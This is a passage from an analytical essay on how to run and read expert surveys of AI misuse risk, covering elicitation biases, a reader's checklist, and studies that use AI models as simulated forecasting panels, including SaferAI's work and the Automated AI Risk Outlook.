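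Researchers can check each respondent with questions whose answers are known, as in Cooke's method, but the questions need to cover different subjects. If they all concern one laboratory trial, a single surprising result could lead a respondent to get most of them wrong.

A range can also be too narrow because the respondent did not allow for chance. A 90% range of 6% to 8% for the result of a trial with 77 novices would be far too narrow even if she were certain of the true success rate.

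### Vivid scenarios

People tend to treat very unlikely events as impossible until asked about them, and then to give them too much weight. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about follow-up work to the 2022 tournament, calls this a "Heisenberg effect", because asking the question changes the answer. Detailed scenarios probably make the overweighting worse, because each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture even though it also makes the scenario less likely.

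The evidence that thinking about a scenario at length makes it seem likelier comes from general research on judgement, but some results in misuse surveys are consistent with it. Righetti's experts put the baseline risk from lone attackers at 0.2% a year, while the experts in the epidemic survey put the risk from all human causes at 0.3%. If both are right, states, larger groups and accidents together add only about 0.1 percentage points. That is possible, but spending five hours thinking about lone attackers may also have made them seem likelier. The two panels were different, so the comparison can't show whether it did.

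One check is to also ask respondents for the risk if the result does not occur. If a respondent's estimates for a pass and for a failure are both above her baseline, the most likely explanation is that imagining the test made an epidemic easier to picture.

A placebo would measure the effect more directly. In the epidemic survey, several different AI results raised the median by similar amounts, so it would help to know how far an irrelevant result would have raised it. A good placebo would be a result that every respondent already knows about, described in as much detail as the real conditions. A high score on a law exam would be a poor one, because it is still news about AI progress. Respondents learn nothing new from a familiar result, so the correct answer is the baseline. If the median rises from 0.3% to 0.6% anyway, part of the rise to 1.5% under a real condition probably has nothing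 to do with the AI result.

Ideally, a separate group would answer each condition, including the placebo, because a respondent who sees thirteen scenarios in a row can tell how they differ and may adjust her answers to look consistent. But separate groups require far more people, and when respondents' estimates differ a hundredfold, chance differences between small groups can hide a real effect. A panel of 46 experts is too small to split into thirteen groups, but it could be split in two, with one half answering the placebo first and the other half answering the main condition first. Researchers could then compare the two groups using only their first answers.

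### Who agrees to answer

Only about 3% of the experts invited to the epidemic survey completed it, and they may have been more worried about the risk than those who did not.

A panel with too many worried people could give a much higher average than the field as a whole. Suppose a fifth of a field is worried and gives an average risk of 3%, while the rest give 0.3%. The field's average is 0.84%, but if worried people make up three-fifths of the panel, the panel's average is 1.92%. Looking only at how much each respondent's estimate changes doesn't solve the problem, because someone who worries about AI is likely to expect a larger change as well.

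Organisers can randomly pick 50 of the people who declined, offer them more money, and ask them only for the baseline and one conditional estimate. If their answers are close to the panel's first answers, selection is less of a concern. Organisers can also include a general question about AI risk from an earlier broad survey of the same field. If 60% of the panel say they are very worried and only 20% of the field did, the organisers can give the worried respondents less weight and report the results with and without that weighting.

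### Agreement after discussion

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel for the laboratory trial agreed more closely after seeing both the result and each other's forecasts. The result would be a good reason to agree. But if panelists moved towards the middle because others were there, they added no information, and their agreement makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

In the cyberattack pilot, the seven experts changed 17 answers on the first four tasks after discussion, and 15 of the changes were towards the average of the other people in their group. Good arguments and social pressure would both produce this pattern. Comparing the groups is more informative, because evidence that persuades one group should also persuade the other if it comes up there. On the fourth task, the two groups moved further apart. This suggests that the experts were influenced partly by the other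 people in their group, but the evidence is weak because each group had only two or three people.

Organisers can separate the two causes by dividing the panel into four groups after the first round. One sees the trial result, one sees the other forecasts, one sees both, and one sees neither. If answers converge as much in the group that sees only the forecasts as in the group that sees only the trial result, much of the agreement is conformity. The group that sees neither shows how much answers shift over three months anyway.

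An easier method is to ask everyone who changes an answer to write down which fact or argument changed it. "I had misread the question" and "I didn't know that companies screen DNA orders" are good reasons. If most people can say only that their answer was far from everyone else's, the first-round answers better reflect how much the panel disagrees.

### A checklist for reading a published study

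- **Order:** Did respondents see the conditions in random order, or always from mild to alarming?
- **Anchors:** Which numbers had they seen before their first answer, and who chose them?
- **Steps:** If the total is a product of many estimates, did anyone also estimate it directly without seeing the product?
- **Format:** How did respondents enter very small probabilities, and did they have examples of a similar size?
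- **Ranges:** Do different people's ranges for the same quantity overlap, and has anyone tested the respondents on questions with known answers?
- **Placebo:** How far did estimates move for a result that should not have mattered?
- **The other outcome:** Did respondents also estimate the risk if the result does not occur, and is the baseline between the two?
- **Selection:** How many people declined, and is anything known about their views?
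- **Rounds:** Are the answers from before the discussion available, and did separate groups end up in the same place?

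## Using AI models as the panel

Many of these checks need more respondents than organisers can recruit. Testing whether the order of the hacking tasks changed the answers would take more than a hundred cybersecurity experts, and SaferAI found nine for its longer study. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates for one attack scenario twice over several weeks, while AI companies kept releasing new models. A language model can answer the same questions in minutes. If someone changes a question, the model can also answer it again with no memory of its earlier answers.

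### SaferAI's simulated experts

SaferAI's nine scenarios required thousands of estimates. Murray and colleagues wrote descriptions of five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each one. The prompt included the baseline figures and a benchmark task. The model had to list the steps needed to solve the task, judge their difficulty, make a first estimate, consider what its range would imply, and then give a final answer. In early experiments, a second round made little difference to the quality of the estimates, so the researchers ran only one. A human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

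Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so the researchers could compare their answers. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were often lower, by up to 70%.

These differences multiply, so if the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack are each 54% lower, the yearly loss is about a tenth as high. The human panel expected a much larger increase in total risk than the AI panel did, in some cases more than ten times as large, and the gap was wider for harder tasks.

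The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did and gave narrower ranges, especially for the most capable models. A few very high answers produced much of the human panel's expected loss, and five personas running on one model are unlikely to give an answer that high. In the earlier example of five answers from 0.01% to 5%, leaving out the highest lowers the mean from 1.28% to 0.35%.

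The simulated experts sometimes estimated less risk from a model that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt said it could solve all the easier ones too. Although this looks like a mistake, Murray and colleagues suggest that Claude may have judged the tasks' difficulty better than their own ranking did. They also suggest that the human experts' estimates may have risen so steadily partly because the experts saw all the tasks together.

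Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues warn that the simulated totals may be systematically too low, which would affect the eight scenarios that no human panel estimated. Scaling those totals up by the gap between the panels in the ransomware scenario would be risky, because the gap may be quite different for state espionage.

### Changing the model or the persona

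*Scalable Delphi* repeated both of SaferAI's human panels with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 in place of the people. One of its two authors also worked on SaferAI's study. Both models' training data ended before the human results came out. On the pilot's five hacking tasks, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5 percentage points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two human groups' estimates differed by 16.6 points.

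This is weaker support than it seems. Group A thought the puzzles resembled the work of making real malware, and Group B doubted it. GPT-5.1's estimates matched one group's, but that isn't evidence that the group was right.

In the ransomware scenario, Opus 4.1 predicted large increases in the number of gangs and attempts when the attackers' model was very capable, while GPT-5.1's estimates stayed closer to the baseline. The risk a simulated panel predicts may therefore depend on which model the organisers choose. The choice of persona matters less. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, and the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the personas had seen a summary of each other's answers, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. Organisers who want a variety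 of opinions should therefore use models from several companies before they write more personas.

The researchers also tested the models on questions with known answers. They gave a panel the scores of all but one AI agent on a hacking benchmark and asked it to estimate the missing score. Across three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by about five points on average, and their estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation became negative on two of the three, so the models had been using what they knew about the agents.

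Most of these questions were about values within a known range. On one benchmark, the panel's largest error was for a missing agent that was better than every agent it had seen. Officials face this situation whenever a company releases its best model yet. The ranges the models gave were also too narrow to rely on, since they contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases.

A simulated panel is most useful for measuring the effect of one piece of evidence. The researchers repeated a 2019 expert survey on sea-level rise with GPT-5.1. When they added ice measurements published after the survey, the model's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. The same method could compare estimates of epidemic risk with and without a VCT result. A fresh copy of the model has no access to earlier answers, so it can't adjust its new ones to look consistent with them.

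### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the epidemic survey, began publishing risk forecasts made entirely by AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a system that runs every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and gives probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources.

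The panel consists of the four models, at most one per family, with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the first four were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Two are from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, which limits the panel's variety.

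The main questions are about catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity. The table compares the models' median forecasts from 10 September with those of the institute's human experts, who answered similar questions in May and June.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Caused by AI** | | | |
| AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Human experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| **Any cause** | | | |
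| AI models | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Human experts | – | 4.2% | 10% |

The models' forecasts are higher than the experts' throughout, but by 2050 nearly all of the difference is in the AI figure. Subtracting that figure from the total leaves very roughly 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts.

The models' forecasts also differed from each other. Opus 5's forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5%. If a new model with a forecast of 1.5% replaced GPT-6 Astra, the published median would fall from 6% to below 4% even though nothing in the world had changed. The panel will change often as new models top the index, so it is safer to follow each model's own forecasts, which the institute also publishes.

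AIRO also includes conditional questions. Each model predicts the top score on the index six months ahead, then estimates the risk if the actual score is higher or lower than expected. The median prediction for March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast distribution, its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise the median from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

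This increase is small compared with the human experts' fivefold increase for the VCT result, but it is conditional on a much less surprising result. If risk rises with the score, the increase can't be more than fourfold, because at fourfold the top quarter of outcomes would account for all of the baseline risk.

The index measures general ability, and a terrorist attack planned with a chatbot's advice might not count as a catastrophe caused by AI. AIRO's separate forecasts for human-caused epidemics and cyber incidents are closer to misuse. Their thresholds are either deaths or equivalent damage, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. The institute's survey on the laboratory trial set its damage threshold at $1 trillion, so the two sets of forecasts are not directly comparable.

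### How well AI models forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's case for AIRO rests partly on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

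Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the market questions, such as whether July would be the warmest on record, can mostly be answered by looking up data. It also suggests that some systems may be largely repeating market prices. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer, but both objections matter for questions about misuse, where there is little data to look up and usually no market to copy.

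A newer comparison by the forecasting site Metaculus used people's current forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding weaker models to a panel can make it worse.

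The Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete individually, is similarly close. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people took the first two places in the last Cup before July and an AI system came third. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by late August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the next Cup. He works with one of the competing companies, but a year earlier he wrote that language models couldn't match the best human forecasters.

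Most of the top systems are built specifically for forecasting. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them. AIRO's panel consists of general models with research tools, so it may be somewhat less accurate than the top systems.

### Conditional questions about rare harms

An AI system can be very good at predicting elections and still be poor at estimating how a test result changes the risk of an epidemic. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted thought the models had probably improved gradually since then but were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute is working on a better measure.

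That measure will work poorly for rare harms. Suppose one forecaster always gives a conditional risk of 0.3% and another always gives 1.5%. After 300 independent questions whose conditions came true, the first would expect about one harmful event and the second four or five, which is barely enough of a difference to tell who is right. If conditions come true one time in ten, organisers would have to ask 3,000 independent questions to get those 300, which is more than anyone could write about epidemics.

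Even a scored question tests only half of the comparison, because if a model passes the VCT, we can see whether an epidemic follows but not what would have happened if the model had failed. Alexander describes a way to estimate that. An AI system forecasts every combination of the relevant conditions, then compares cases that differ only in the condition being studied. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, so the method is feasible for an AI system but not for a person. At least one company does something like this, but no study has shown how well it works.

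AI models may also agree because they were trained on the same texts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question.

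About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people. The same could happen with estimates of misuse risk. A model trained on text about the epidemic survey may answer 0.3% and 1.5% because the experts did, and AIRO's models can find such figures while searching the web. If that happens, agreement between the models and human panels isn't evidence that either is right.

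When Murray and colleagues estimated the risk from the AI of late 2025, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the experts and also used its Cybench score to set one of the two levels of ability. The model was in effect estimating how much an attacker would gain from a model like itself. It might judge its own strengths better than an outsider would, but Kauk cites research that found models' insight into themselves unreliable. Its developer's training could also have made it more inclined to understate or overstate the risk. In Kauk's survey, more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risk estimates, rising from 7% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. More capable models may estimate the risk more accurately, or their developers may just train them differently.

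AI forecasters, like human ones, have a poor record of predicting AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and that AI solved one within months. As with human panels, it is therefore better to estimate the chance of a test result from recent trends than to ask the panel for it.

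### Tests worth running

Researchers could now give GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 the same briefing as the 77 human forecasters and ask them to predict how many novices would succeed in Active Site's trial. Both models' training data ended before the trial began in the summer of 2025, so without web access, neither should know the result. The human forecasters overestimated the number of successes among novices who used models, expecting about five times as many as there were, so the two models could be much more accurate.

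Researchers could then test whether the same models' conditional estimates match the estimates they give after learning the result. They would ask one copy to estimate the outbreak risk if a trial found what Active Site's did, then tell a fresh copy that the trial had really found this and ask it to estimate the risk. If the copies have the same information, their answers should match apart from random variation, which the researchers can measure by repeating each question. This comparison is harder with people because they remember their first answer and learn other things in the meantime.

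For newer models, the organisers need unpublished results. Active Site plans to repeat its trial and could collect forecasts from people and AI systems before it analyses the data. Asking about each of the 22 smaller steps as well as the main result would give many more answers to score, although they would not be independent of each other.

The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to practise on conditional questions with known answers. Researchers can load a saved game and play it many times with and without a single change, to see what difference the change makes. They can make a disaster rare and still observe it thousands of times. Because the game is simpler than the world, a system that fails at these questions shouldn't be trusted to judge real risks, though success wouldn't prove that it can.

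It would also help to run AIRO's questions twice, once as they are run now and once with the models blocked from pages that contain published risk estimates. If the forecasts change a lot, the models have been relying on those estimates. Organisers can then decide whether they want a summary of existing opinion, which AI models can produce cheaply, or a new judgment, which would still require recruiting people.
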